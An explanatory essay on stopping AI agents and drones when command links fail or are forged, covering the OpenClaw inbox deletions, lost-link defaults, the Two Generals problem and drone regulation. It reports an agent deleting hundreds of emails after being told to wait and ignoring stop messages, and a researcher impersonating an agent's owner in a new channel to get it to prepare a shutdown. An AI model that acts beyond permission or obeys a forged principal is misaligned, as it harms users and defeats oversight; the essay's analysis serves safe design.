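# Stopping deployed autonomous agents when the link may fail or be forged

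## What has to go right for a stop order to work?

A stop order is a message from someone with authority telling a machine to stop what it is doing. Operators of drones, trains, factories and weapons depend on such orders, as do users of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The order usually travels over a radio or network link, which creates two problems that a switch on the machine itself avoids. The link may fail, so that a real order has no effect, and someone else may use it to send a false one. Even with a working link and no attacker, much can still go wrong, as an incident with an email inbox showed in February 2026.

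### The OpenClaw inbox case

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose developers advertise that it clears inboxes, sends emails and manages calendars (Fortune, 2026). The agent ran on a Mac mini, and Yue wrote to it from her phone. She had asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting anyway. At 6:00 pm, according to a screenshot described by Willison (2026), who reproduced her posts, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent went on issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and ended every process on it. By then, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director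 handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent had deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue's explanation covers only why the deleting began. A language model can take in a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, OpenClaw compresses the older part into a summary, a step called compaction. The agent had followed her instruction for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary omitted the instruction. She had also deleted every standing instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but told a questioner that she might have missed one, so even the reason the deleting began is not quite settled.

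Compaction does not explain why three stop orders in a row had no effect. The cause was probably the harness, the software that passes messages to an AI model and carries out its actions. At the time, OpenClaw's harness aborted a run only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit, interrupt. The code change that replaced this list, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows the old version. "Stop don't do anything" did not match because it contains more than the single word "stop". The harness treated any message not on the list as ordinary conversation, and by default it held ordinary messages until the current run ended, according to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (2026), a document from that January. If Yue had kept the default, her orders were waiting behind the deletions she wanted to halt. That last step is an inference from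 the code and the documentation; she has not confirmed it in the posts that the press quoted.

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* recounts that readers told Yue a bare "stop" would have triggered the abort. The developers evidently did not think users should have to know that. Within days they released a version that recognised many more phrases, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), and OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of Yue's messages. In late April they also changed the default so that ordinary messages reach the model during a run (OpenClaw Newsletter, 2026). An action already under way still finishes first.

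### Seven steps

A stop order works only if each of the following happens. All of them can fail in quite ordinary ways.

1. Someone decides to stop the machine. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, as Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts. He died ten days later.
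2. That person sends the order. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child, who has no account and so no way to tell it anything.
3. The order arrives. A text message written in an underground car park stays on the phone until the phone finds a signal.
4. The receiver accepts it as genuine. A bank clerk takes a call from an unfamiliar number asking to halt a payment, rings back to check, and the money leaves in the meantime.
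5. The agent acts on it. Until a fix in June 2026, according to that month's OpenClaw Newsletter, "/stop" did nothing while a compaction that the user had requested was in progress, because the developers had given that operation no way to receive an abort signal.
6. The effects cease. A printer goes on printing the pages already in its memory after the user has cancelled the job.
7. The sender learns that they have ceased. Someone who turns off the oven from a phone app and sees no confirmation has to drive home and look.

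A stop order is less reliable than any single step it depends on. If every step worked 99 times in 100, independently of the others, about seven stop orders in 100 would still fail.

Yue's orders probably failed at the fourth step, in a more basic way than the bank clerk's, because the harness never recognised the words as an order and so the question of who had sent them did not come up. She was lucky at the seventh step. The agent's commands kept appearing on her phone, so she knew within about three minutes that her messages were not working. If the agent had deleted quietly, she might have put the phone away. She stopped it by ending the processes on the Mac mini, which did not require the agent to receive, recognise or obey anything, but did require her to be within running distance.

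### Interference and silence

A machine's command link is the channel its operators use to send it orders. Yue used a chat app, and drones often use radio. Jamming means blocking the signal, for instance by drowning it in noise. Spoofing means sending a forged message that appears to come from a legitimate source, and forged radio signals have halted trains. Replay is similar to spoofing but takes less skill, because the attacker only records a genuine message and sends it again later. For example, an attacker could record a real stop order for a train and resend it the next day to halt the train again.

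Authentication checks that a message comes from someone entitled to send it and that nobody has altered it. A replayed message can pass a simple check of this kind because its contents and its sender's mark are both real, so the receiver also needs a way to tell old messages from new ones.

Silence is harder to interpret than a forged message because the receiver can't distinguish an operator who has nothing to say from one whose transmitter is dead. Many systems therefore use a heartbeat, a regular message whose absence indicates that something is wrong. The machine then follows its loss-of-link default, which might be to carry on, halt, or return to where it started. Halting is a sensible default only if it leads to a safe state, a condition in which the halted system does no further harm. A stopped escalator is in a safe state, but Perez notes that a stopped chemical plant may not be,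 since an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process was controlling.

### Missed stops and false stops

Each of these failures leads to either a missed stop, in which a genuine stop order does not take effect, or a false stop, in which the agent halts because of a forged order, a mistaken order or a loss of signal.

| | The machine halts | The machine carries on |
|---|---|---|
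| Someone with authority has ordered a stop and means it | The stop works | Missed stop |
| The order is forged or mistaken, or there is only silence | False stop | Normal operation |

The machine cannot directly detect which row it is in, so it needs a rule for when to halt, given a message or a silence. A looser rule halts it for more of the genuine orders but also for more of the false ones. The best setting depends on how bad each error is. Suppose a signal has probability *p* of being a genuine order, a missed stop causes a loss *M*, and a false stop causes a loss *F*. The expected loss is *pM* from carrying on and (1 − *p*)*F* from halting, so halting is better whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed stop is nine times as bad as a false one, the machine should halt for any signal with more than one chance in ten of being genuine, and many of its halts may then be false.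 If a false stop is nine times as bad, it should halt only above nine chances in ten, and will ignore some genuine orders.

Better evidence is the way out of this trade-off because it lets the machine tell the two cases apart more reliably. Authentication provides such evidence, but it also means that a genuine order has no effect if the operator has lost the key.

The same argument has arisen over escalator stop buttons. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. After the death in Somerville, the Boston authority ran a campaign urging people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.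 Two incidents prove little about the campaign's effect, but they illustrate the choice each authority faced between the risk of falls from needless stops and the risk that nobody would stop an escalator that had trapped a rider.

OpenClaw's developers have changed which phrases stop a run. They match whole messages so that a request that merely contains the word "stop" does not end the run. The first version of their February fix included a test requiring that "do not do that" leave the run going, but the version they released treats the phrase as a stop. This would have helped Yue, but a user who types exactly those words to veto one step loses the whole run. The current documentation no longer lists "wait", one of the original six triggers, perhaps because people say it to an assistant for many reasons.

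An attacker can deliberately exploit a loose rule by forging an order. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts and access to a private server on the chat service Discord, and recruited twenty researchers to interact with them. One researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent noticed that his user ID did not match the owner's and asked for verification. The Decoder reported that when he opened a new private channel under the same false name, the agent accepted him as the owner without checking the ID and prepared to shut the system down.

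### What there is to stop in an AI agent

Definitions of an AI agent vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. To be included, an agent had to work with minimal oversight, pursue complex goals, handle loosely specified tasks, and change things in the world through tools. In practice, this meant making at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions and having permission to write to a computer as well as read from it.

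How to stop an agent depends on its parts. The model produces text. The harness reads that text and carries out any requested action with a tool such as a mail program or a web browser. Credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) let those tools act on other systems. Perez points out that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and nothing is sent until the software that holds the account acts on it. Models do not always comply with a stop order that reaches them, but the harness is conventional software, and conventional measures halt it whatever the model produces: ending its processes, closing its accounts or withdrawing its credentials, which is called revocation.

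Stopping an agent is harder than cutting the power to a single machine, mainly because the agent's parts are often in different places and under different owners. The model may run in its maker's data centre and the harness on a user's computer, while the mailbox belongs to a third company. Each of these parties can stop some part of the system, but Perez argues that none can stop all of it. Yue could reach the harness. Someone who could reach only the mail provider might have revoked the agent's access to the mailbox, which would have ended the deletions but left the agent running and able to continue any other task it had credentials for.

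The agent may also have started work that does not depend on the run that launched it. OpenClaw's "/stop" also stops any sub-agents (agents that the first one launched), and the reply includes how many it stopped. The documentation gives a separate command for background processes. Restarting the harness cannot replace either command, because under the current rules in OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a run interrupted by an orderly restart resumes afterwards, while a run that the user explicitly stopped does not.

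It also matters who can issue a stop order. Unplugging a machine requires being in the room, but the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied took messages from owners and strangers over Discord and email. Commands and ordinary messages arrived through the same channels, so anyone who could write to the agents could attempt to stop them.

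## Can a sender ever be sure that a stop order arrived?

The agent's commands kept appearing on Summer Yue's phone, so she could tell that her stop orders were failing. An operator who cannot watch the machine has to rely on a reply, and a link that loses orders can lose replies too. A genuine reply shows that the order arrived, but if none comes, the machine may never have received the order, or it may have halted and its reply been lost. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that adding more messages, such as a confirmation of the reply, cannot give both ends certainty.

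### The Two Generals problem

Two generals, each commanding half of an army, want to attack an enemy camped between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have not agreed on a plan, so neither will attack without some communication, and they can communicate only by sending a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described this problem in 1975, with two gangs of criminals instead of armies. The database researcher Jim Gray made it famous in *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978), where he turned the gangs into generals.

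Suppose the first general sends "attack at dawn". He does not know whether the messenger got through, so he waits for a reply before attacking. The second general sends one, but she does not know whether it got through, and she knows that he will not attack without it. She therefore waits for him to confirm her reply, and he then does not know whether his confirmation got through.

A short proof shows that no cleverer scheme avoids this problem. Suppose a protocol exists under which the generals never attack alone and sometimes attack together. Of all the exchanges that end in an attack, consider one with the fewest delivered messages. It contains at least one message, because the generals do not attack without communicating. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. The receiver must also attack either way, since otherwise the sender would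 attack alone whenever the message was lost. The generals would therefore attack even without that message, so a shorter exchange also ends in an attack, which is a contradiction.

*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains the result in terms of what each general knows. B learns the plan from the first message, A learns from the reply that B knows it, and B learns from the next message that A knows that B knows. A joint attack requires every such layer of knowledge at once, a condition called common knowledge, but each message adds only one layer. It follows that if a protocol ensures neither general ever attacks alone, then neither ever attacks, which is how *Common knowledge revisited* states the theorem.

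Stopping a machine is usually easier than this. The machine can halt as soon as it receives the order, whether or not the operator knows that the order arrived, and the operator can find out from a single reply. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the two ends will agree on what to do, which matters most when halting alone does harm. Suppose one machine pumps water into a tank while another pumps it out. The tank runs dry if only the first halts and overflows if only the second does. Each machine should therefore halt only if the other does, so if they can communicate only over a link that loses messages, they face the same problem as the generals.

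### What repetition can achieve

Most operators would accept a high chance of success. If each attempt to send the order has an independent 50% chance of arriving, the probability that ten attempts all fail is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

*Coordination Through Stochastic Channels*, by Fraigniaud, Patt-Shamir and Rajsbaum, studies two parties who start with different plans and exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds. Each message arrives with probability *p*, and its sender never learns directly whether it did. If *p* is at least one half, no protocol can reduce the chance that the two end up disagreeing after *r* rounds below (1 − *p*)^*r*. Patt-Shamir (2026) restates this result for yes-or-no decisions in *Consensus with Stochastic Broadcast*. A simple rule achieves this minimum for stop orders. The operator repeats the order every round, and the machine halts if it receives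 it even once. Replies from the machine do not lower the chance of disagreement, but they help the operator decide when to try something else.

On links that lose more than half their messages, a different rule does better, in which each party adopts the other's plan on hearing it. This rule is unsuitable for stopping a machine, because an operator who heard that the machine planned to continue would have to drop the stop order.

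This assumes that each message succeeds or fails independently, but real failures often happen together. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that someone is jamming the whole link, in which case no attempt gets through. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^*n*, which never falls below 5%.

| Attempts on each link | One link, never jammed | One link, jammed 5% of the time | Two such links, jammed independently |
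|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 52.5% | 27.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 8.0% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.26% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 5.0% | 0.25% |

After ten attempts on one link that may be jammed, ten more lower the failure rate from 5.1% to 5.0%. A single attempt on a second link lowers it to 2.7%, even if that link has all the same defects. No number of further retries on the first link would lower it that far.

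Yue's three messages in three minutes were the less useful kind of retry because they all used the same channel. If they were all waiting in one queue, a fourth would have waited there too. She switched to a second channel when she ran to the Mac mini.

The second link has to be independent of the first, though. If there is a 1% chance that a single event, such as a power cut at the operator's building, disables both links, the failure rate cannot fall below 1% however often the operator tries. The percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Halpern, in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, points out that the probability of losing a message is often difficult to characterise in the situations the Two Generals problem represents. I expect the chance of a shared failure to be even harder to estimate, but an operator can at least list the events that would disable both links.

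### Orders that came too late

In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the US Navy's intelligence ship *Liberty* was off the coast of Egypt. Washington sent five messages ordering it to stay at least 100 nautical miles from the war zone. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-007-1*, the messages were misrouted or dropped, and none reached the ship before Israeli forces attacked it. The attack by aircraft and patrol boats killed 34 Americans and injured 171 (Stroh, 2009, *Attack on the USS Liberty*).

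If each message had independently had a 50% chance of arriving in time, the chance of all five failing would have been about 3%. A shared weakness in the relay system seems a likelier explanation than bad luck. The case also shows that a stop order can fail without enemy interference, and that for the people on board, an order that arrives after the attack is no better than one that never arrives.

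The other case is a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network, which Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in November 1988. It spread much faster than he had intended and overloaded the machines it reached. Morris had no way to order the copies to stop, so he and a friend at Harvard sent programmers an anonymous message with instructions for killing the worm and keeping it from returning. According to the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, the message got through too late because the network route was clogged.

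The worm had helped to clog the network, and many administrators had disconnected their computers to protect them, which also cut off their own email. So the message was most likely to fail when people needed it. The same could happen to someone who tries to stop an AI agent through a chat account that the agent is flooding with messages. Retries would make the congestion worse, but a telephone call to whoever runs the server would not depend on the account.

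### When an opponent picks which messages to lose

A jammer can do more damage than random loss by choosing when to interfere. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) considers an opponent who decides which messages get through but cannot read them. Against this opponent, the lowest achievable chance of disagreement after *R* rounds is 1/*R*. After ten rounds, that is one in ten, compared with about one in a thousand when half the messages are lost at random.

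The protocol that achieves this, which Varghese and Lynch published in 1996, works by hiding the moment that matters:

1. One party picks a secret whole number *k* between 1 and *R* at random and attaches it to its messages.
2. Each party keeps count of how far the confirmations have gone. It reaches level 1 when it has heard the other's starting position, level 2 when it learns that the other has reached level 1, and so on.
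3. After *R* rounds, a party acts only if it knows *k*, knows that both sides started out willing to act, and has reached at least level *k*.

The opponent can leave the two parties at most one level apart by cutting the link partway through. They disagree only if *k* falls on that gap, and the opponent does not know *k*.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no protocol can reduce the chance of disagreement below 1/*R*. A party must not act if no messages arrive, and must act if all of them do. Their proof connects these two cases by a chain of *R* steps, each of which can raise a party's probability of acting by at most the chance of disagreement. The probability must rise from 0 to 1 over the chain, so the chance of disagreement must be at least 1/*R*.

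Randomness can help two machines avoid halting separately, but it does not get a stop order through a jammed link. If the opponent blocks every message, neither party acts, and the protocol counts that as agreement even though the machine keeps running.

### What silence means

Someone jams the link in the table 5% of the time, and otherwise it delivers half of all messages in each direction. If an operator sends one stop order and hears nothing, there is a 31% chance that the order arrived and only the reply was lost. If the machine replies to every order it receives, jamming becomes a more likely explanation than bad luck after eleven unanswered attempts, though a sensible operator would try another channel well before then.

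Repeating the order until a reply arrives works if two conditions hold, according to *Heartbeat* (Aguilera, Chen and Toueg, 1997). The link must be "fair", meaning that a message sent repeatedly forever keeps arriving, which rules out a permanently jammed link. The receiver must also keep running, because if it crashes before replying, the sender repeats the order forever. *Heartbeat* proves that, without extra information about crashes, no protocol can both deliver reliably and eventually stop sending, even if the link loses only finitely many messages.

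In one method, the sender counts the heartbeats that arrive from the receiver and sends another copy of its message only when the count has risen, so it stops sending to a machine that has permanently gone silent. This saves traffic, but it would be a poor rule for stop orders. If a jammer blocks only the link back to the operator, the machine can still receive orders, and the operator should keep sending them.

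A failure detector is a component that guesses which machines have crashed. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), started from the difficulty of telling a crashed machine from one that is merely "very slow" when message delays have no limit. They judged detectors by two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every crashed machine, and accuracy limits how often it suspects working ones. Completeness alone is not enough, because a detector could achieve it by suspecting every machine.

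In the usual design, the detector suspects any machine whose heartbeat is late. If the heartbeat then arrives, the detector withdraws the suspicion and waits longer next time, which reduces false alarms on a slow network. But an attacker who can repeatedly delay heartbeats can lengthen the wait and so postpone the discovery of a real failure. In Chandra and Toueg's main model, every message eventually arrives, so silence means either that the machine has crashed or that its message is late. On a link that an enemy can jam, a silent machine may also be working at full speed but cut off.

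How long to wait before suspecting that a machine has crashed depends on what happens if the suspicion is wrong. Chandra and Toueg designed their algorithms so that a false suspicion only causes delay. Isis, a toolkit for building distributed systems, instead removed a suspected machine from every group it belonged to, so that the others treated it as crashed whether or not it was. Mistakes were therefore disruptive, and the version of Isis current at the time waited more than ten seconds before suspecting a machine. But this approach is useful for stopping a machine that does not answer, because the other machines can stop interacting with it even if the order never reaches it.

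The machine at the other end faces the same ambiguity. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, Gray described what can happen when the telephone line between two working computers breaks. Each concludes the other is down and takes charge, and both may pay out the same ten dollars. His remedy was to have at least three computers. With three, a computer that loses touch with both others has reason to think it is the one cut off, and can stand down while the other two carry on.

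Another way to avoid the problem is a lease, which is permission that expires unless the operator renews it. The machine halts when the lease expires, so no stop order has to arrive. If the machine's clock works and the machine obeys it, an operator who has stopped renewing the lease can be sure that the machine has halted after the expiry time, even without a reply.

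## What should a machine do when its command link goes silent?

With a lease, a machine eventually halts if it receives nothing from its operator. That suits a machine that can halt harmlessly, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and a drone that lands wherever it is may land on a motorway. Designers therefore have to choose among several loss-of-link defaults before the machine sets out, because nobody can correct the choice once the link has gone.

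### The options

The machine can carry on with its task. This does no harm if the operator had no orders to send, but a stop order sent during the silence has no effect. The machine can also hold position, which means hovering for a multirotor drone and circling for an aeroplane. Holding gives the link time to recover, but only until the battery or fuel runs low, so the designer also needs to specify what the machine does then.

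A machine that returns to where it started usually gets closer to the operator's antenna, which helps restore the link. American bomber crews in the Cold War followed a similar rule and turned back at a set point unless they received an order to attack. To return, the machine must know where it is, and the way back must be clear.

Landing or stopping at once ends the task soonest, but it can endanger or obstruct people nearby, as when robotaxis halted in traffic and blocked emergency vehicles. Finally, the machine can destroy itself. Rockets that stray off course do this, and an army may want a secret aircraft to do the same rather than let an enemy capture it. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a training page for pilots, recommends a milder version for civil drones: planning "flight termination points" in advance, where a drone can come down if recovering it is not feasible.

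### Comparing the defaults by expected cost

The earlier formula for when to halt counted the harm of halting only if the halt was a mistake. This underestimates the harm for a machine in the air, since a drone that drops onto a road hits the same cars whether or not somebody ordered it down. Let *A* be the harm that a default behavior causes whenever the link fails, *B* the extra harm if somebody wanted the machine to stop, and *q* the probability that somebody did. The expected harm is then *A* + *qB*.

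The table applies this to a small multirotor drone surveying fields and to a large uncrewed cargo aircraft approaching a busy airport. The costs are invented, and one unit is the cost of repeating the survey flight.

| Default | Survey drone | If *q* is 2% | Cargo aircraft | If *q* is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 + 200*q* | 4.0 | 5 + 200*q* | 9 |
| Hold position | 1 + 100*q* | 3.0 | 40 + 150*q* | 43 |
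| Return | 1 + 20*q* | 1.4 | 30 + 150*q* | 33 |
| Come down at once | 2 + 5*q* | 2.1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Destroy itself | 50 | 50 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The survey drone should return. If *q* were below about 0.6%, it should carry on, because the operator would almost never have wanted it to stop. If *q* were above about 7%, it should land where it is, because landing in the field below would put it in a nearly safe state.

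If a stop order is more likely than not, the cargo aircraft should turn back. Otherwise, it should continue on its planned route and land. It should not come down at once even if *q* is 100%, because an operator who wanted to end the flight would have meant for it to land at an airport, which it will do anyway if it continues.

*q* is easy to underestimate because a lost link and a stop order can have the same cause. A drone that wanders off course may lose its signal behind a hill, and its operator wants to stop it because it is wandering. The chance that somebody wants the machine to stop may therefore be much higher during a silence than in an ordinary minute of flight.

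### The settings of an open autopilot

PX4, an open-source autopilot that many drone makers use, leaves the choice to the owner. These were the main settings and their initial values in version 1.15, which its developers released in 2024:

| Setting | What it controls | Initial value |
|---|---|---|
| COM_RC_LOSS_T | Silence from the hand controller that counts as a loss | 0.5 seconds |
| NAV_RCL_ACT | Response to losing the hand controller | Return |
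| COM_DL_LOSS_T | Silence from the ground station that counts as a loss | 10 seconds |
| NAV_DLL_ACT | Response to losing the ground station | None |
| COM_FAIL_ACT_T | Time spent holding position before the response | 5 seconds |
| RTL_RETURN_ALT | Height for the flight home | 60 metres |

The owner can instead set the machine to hold, land, stop its motors, or "terminate". Terminating sets every output to a preset emergency value and can release a parachute.

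If the drone loses the hand controller's signal, it pauses for a few seconds and then flies home. It continues its mission if it loses only the ground station's signal, presumably because many owners use the ground station just to watch the flight. An owner who plans to send stop orders from the ground station has to change that setting, or the drone will continue its mission when it can no longer receive them.

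The height setting makes a returning drone climb first so that it clears trees and houses. A drone inspecting the underside of a bridge would hit the bridge if it made the same climb.

In ArduPilot, the other leading open autopilot, the default response depends on the aircraft. Multirotors return when they lose the hand controller's signal, while an aeroplane flying a programmed mission continues it. This difference fits the table above, since an aeroplane has no easy way to stop.

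### Lost-link procedure in controlled airspace

Large drones fly in the same airspace as airliners and follow instrument flight rules, under which air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. In June 2023 the American standards body RTCA published DO-400, a lost-link procedure for these drones. According to the scope statement of RTCA's *Guidance Material* (2023), the procedure covers every phase of flight from taxiing onwards but excludes small and recreational drones, helicopters, and emergencies.

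Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, describe how such a procedure unfolds:

1. Detection. Links often fade before they fail, like a phone call on a train entering a tunnel, so somebody has to define when the link counts as lost.
2. Waiting. The aircraft allows a set time for the link to recover. A 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) proposed 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and four minutes elsewhere.
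3. Notice. The aircraft's transponder, which answers radar with a four-digit code, switches to 7400. The pilot may also still be able to talk to the controllers.
4. First segment. The aircraft generally continues on its current route for a set period, which gives controllers time to move other traffic.
5. Second segment. The aircraft follows a pre-programmed route, which might continue to the destination, divert to another airport or circle at a fixed point. Under DO-400, an arriving aircraft flies as far as controllers have already cleared it to go, then follows the published approach in its flight plan and lands.
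6. Recovery. If the link returns, the pilot and controllers agree on a route before the flight goes back to normal.

People have disagreed even about what counts as a lost link. GAIT's *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft into Non-Segregated Airspace*, written by a group of drone specialists before 2012, quotes several competing definitions. The FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016) told American controllers that a failure in either direction is enough, so a link counts as lost even if the aircraft can still receive a stop order but its replies no longer reach the pilot.

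The procedure is meant mainly to make a drone predictable when it loses its command link. According to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link*, the working group wanted other pilots and controllers to know what such a drone would do without knowing its type or operator. Previously, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had written a separate procedure into each operator's waiver. Controllers cannot order a drone to turn when its link is lost, so they have to move other aircraft out of its way, and they can only do that if they know where it is going.

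Landing is a weak point because a pilot aboard normally has to see the runway before touching down. Sakakeeny and colleagues assumed that a drone would need the most precise class of instrument landing system. At the Texas cargo airport they studied, only one runway end had such a system. At the time of their work, regulators had not certified any landing system for routine use by uncrewed aircraft.

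### How controllers cope with a silent drone

Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues tested several lost-link defaults for the FAA in *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (2019). Ten working air traffic controllers, in pairs, handled simulated traffic in a simplified version of the airspace around Oakland, California. None had worked with drones before. Each pair went through 15 scenarios of about half an hour. In twelve of them, one or two drones lost their link, and the other three were ordinary. Afterward the controllers ranked the procedures by difficulty, with 1 as the easiest.

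| What the silent drone did | Mean rank |
|---|---|
| No lost link | 1.0 |
| Arriving drone continued and landed as planned | 2.8 |
| Departing drone turned back at once | 3.5 |
| Departing drone circled once, then turned back | 3.9 |
| Passing drone diverted to another airport | 5.2 |
| Two drones lost their links in overlapping periods | 5.4 |
| Arriving drone landed against the flow of traffic | 6.2 |

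When a drone lost its link and carried on as planned, controllers handling departures had so little to do that they did not consider it a lost link. In the hardest case, the drone also carried on by default, but its flight plan relied on a forecast. After the link failed, the wind shifted and the airport reversed its landing direction. The drone still flew its programmed approach, so controllers held other aircraft on the ground to make room. Departures fell to about 20 per scenario, compared with 26 or 27 in the other arrival scenarios. The default was reasonable when it was programmed but became wrong during the flight, and nobody could update it.

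Thompson and colleagues compared having a silent drone turn back at once with having it circle first. They found that neither procedure had a consistent advantage and recommended that each airport pick one and keep to it. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow eight times when the drone turned back at once and five times when it circled first, but most of these events did not involve the silent drone. The controllers ranked circling first as slightly harder.

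The results probably make the procedures look better than they are, because every drone did what it was supposed to do and its pilot could still talk to the controllers. The controllers therefore rarely looked up the written procedure. All ten approved of adding lost-link routes to the charts they already use for ordinary arrivals and departures, so that they would not have to search a waiver for them.

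### The rules in the United States and Europe

Part 107, the American rules for small drones flown within the pilot's sight, makes the pilot responsible for ensuring that a loss of control creates no undue hazard, but does not prescribe a default response. For larger drones, the FAA's *Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems* instructs an air traffic controller who sees code 7400, which signals a lost link, to find the procedure in the drone's certificate or waiver and make sure the drone can follow it. If the drone departs from that procedure, the controller follows the chapter on emergencies.

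In August 2025 the FAA also proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight at or below 400 feet. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would need procedures for lost communications and would have to report each loss, and manufacturers would have to protect drones from deliberate electronic interference. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, with its content not yet public. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline.

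The European Union's product rules for drones, Regulation 2019/945, require most classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or else end the flight with less danger to others, but let the manufacturer choose the method. According to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*, a 2025 update to Europe's rules of the air added a transponder code for radio failure in crewed aircraft but none for larger drones that lose their link.

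In May 2026, Britain adopted transponder code 7400, which signals that a drone has lost its command link. The operator briefs controllers on the lost-link route before the flight. Under the UK CAA's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026), controllers treat a drone that sends the code but flies a different route as an unknown aircraft. This is a sensible precaution, because the code shows only that the link has failed, and flying the briefed route is evidence that the drone's default response is working. ICAO is still developing a common procedure.

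### When the default itself fails

On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators in Maryland lost their link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, during a test flight. It should have returned to base, but a software fault prevented this. The helicopter flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, The New York Times reported that month. The operators regained control through a second ground station and landed it safely.

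The US Army launched an RQ-7 Shadow drone from Fort Huachuca, Arizona, on 31 January 2017 and lost contact with it. Nine days later somebody found it in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, roughly 600 miles away and far beyond the normal range of its control link. A Shadow is supposed to turn back when it loses its link. Early press reports did not establish whether the return procedure failed to start or started and went wrong.

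In April 2006, a Predator B drone on border patrol crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot deliberately triggered its lost-link procedure. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the pilot had switched to a second console after the first locked up. A lever on the second console was in the position that cuts off fuel, so the engine stopped. The pilot saw the drone losing height but did not realise why. He shut down the ground transmitter so that the drone would begin the procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course, but it could not climb with its engine stopped.

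In effect, the pilot used silence as a command. This can be a useful last resort when ordinary commands fail, but the machine's default response to silence must suit its actual condition. The Predator's procedure was written for an aircraft with its engine running.

Such failures can change which default is best. Suppose the survey drone's return procedure fails once in fifty attempts, and the drone then flies away at a cost of 100. The expected cost of returning rises from 1.4 to about 3.4, so landing at once, with an expected cost of 2.1, becomes the better choice if it works reliably. Operators can measure such failure rates only by cutting the link in tests, since real link losses are too rare and too varied to give much data.

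### Jamming and false positions

Anyone who can jam the link can choose when and where to trigger the loss-of-link default. Jamming causes a missed stop if the default is to carry on, and a false stop if it is to halt. The designer can only choose between these two failures, so it helps to know which one an attacker is likely to want. For example, a thief wants a delivery drone to land, while someone who has already sent a drone towards a crowd wants it to carry on.

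The figures in the table are averages over places where the link might fail by accident. Landing the survey drone does little harm on average because most of the land below it is empty, but a jammer can wait until the drone is over a motorway. A designer who expects jamming should consider the worst place on the route as well as the average one. The designer can vary the default by location, so that the drone lands if it is over a field and continues to the next field if it is over a road. A second command link also helps if the jammer can't block both.

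Varying the default by location, like returning home, works only if the machine can determine its position. Most drones do this using satellite signals, which are faint by the time they reach the ground, and a jammer that blocks the command link may block these too. Without a position, a drone cannot find its way home, and a multirotor can usually do little better than descend where it is.

An attacker can also forge the satellite signals, because the civil GPS signals carry no authentication. In June 2012 a group led by Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this on a small, hovering helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico. The false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot descended to compensate, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground. Kerns, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys published the analysis in 2014 as *Unmanned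 Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing*. The experiment showed that an attacker could take over a civil drone's navigation without interfering with its command link, but it was weaker evidence that anyone could steer a military aircraft over a long distance.

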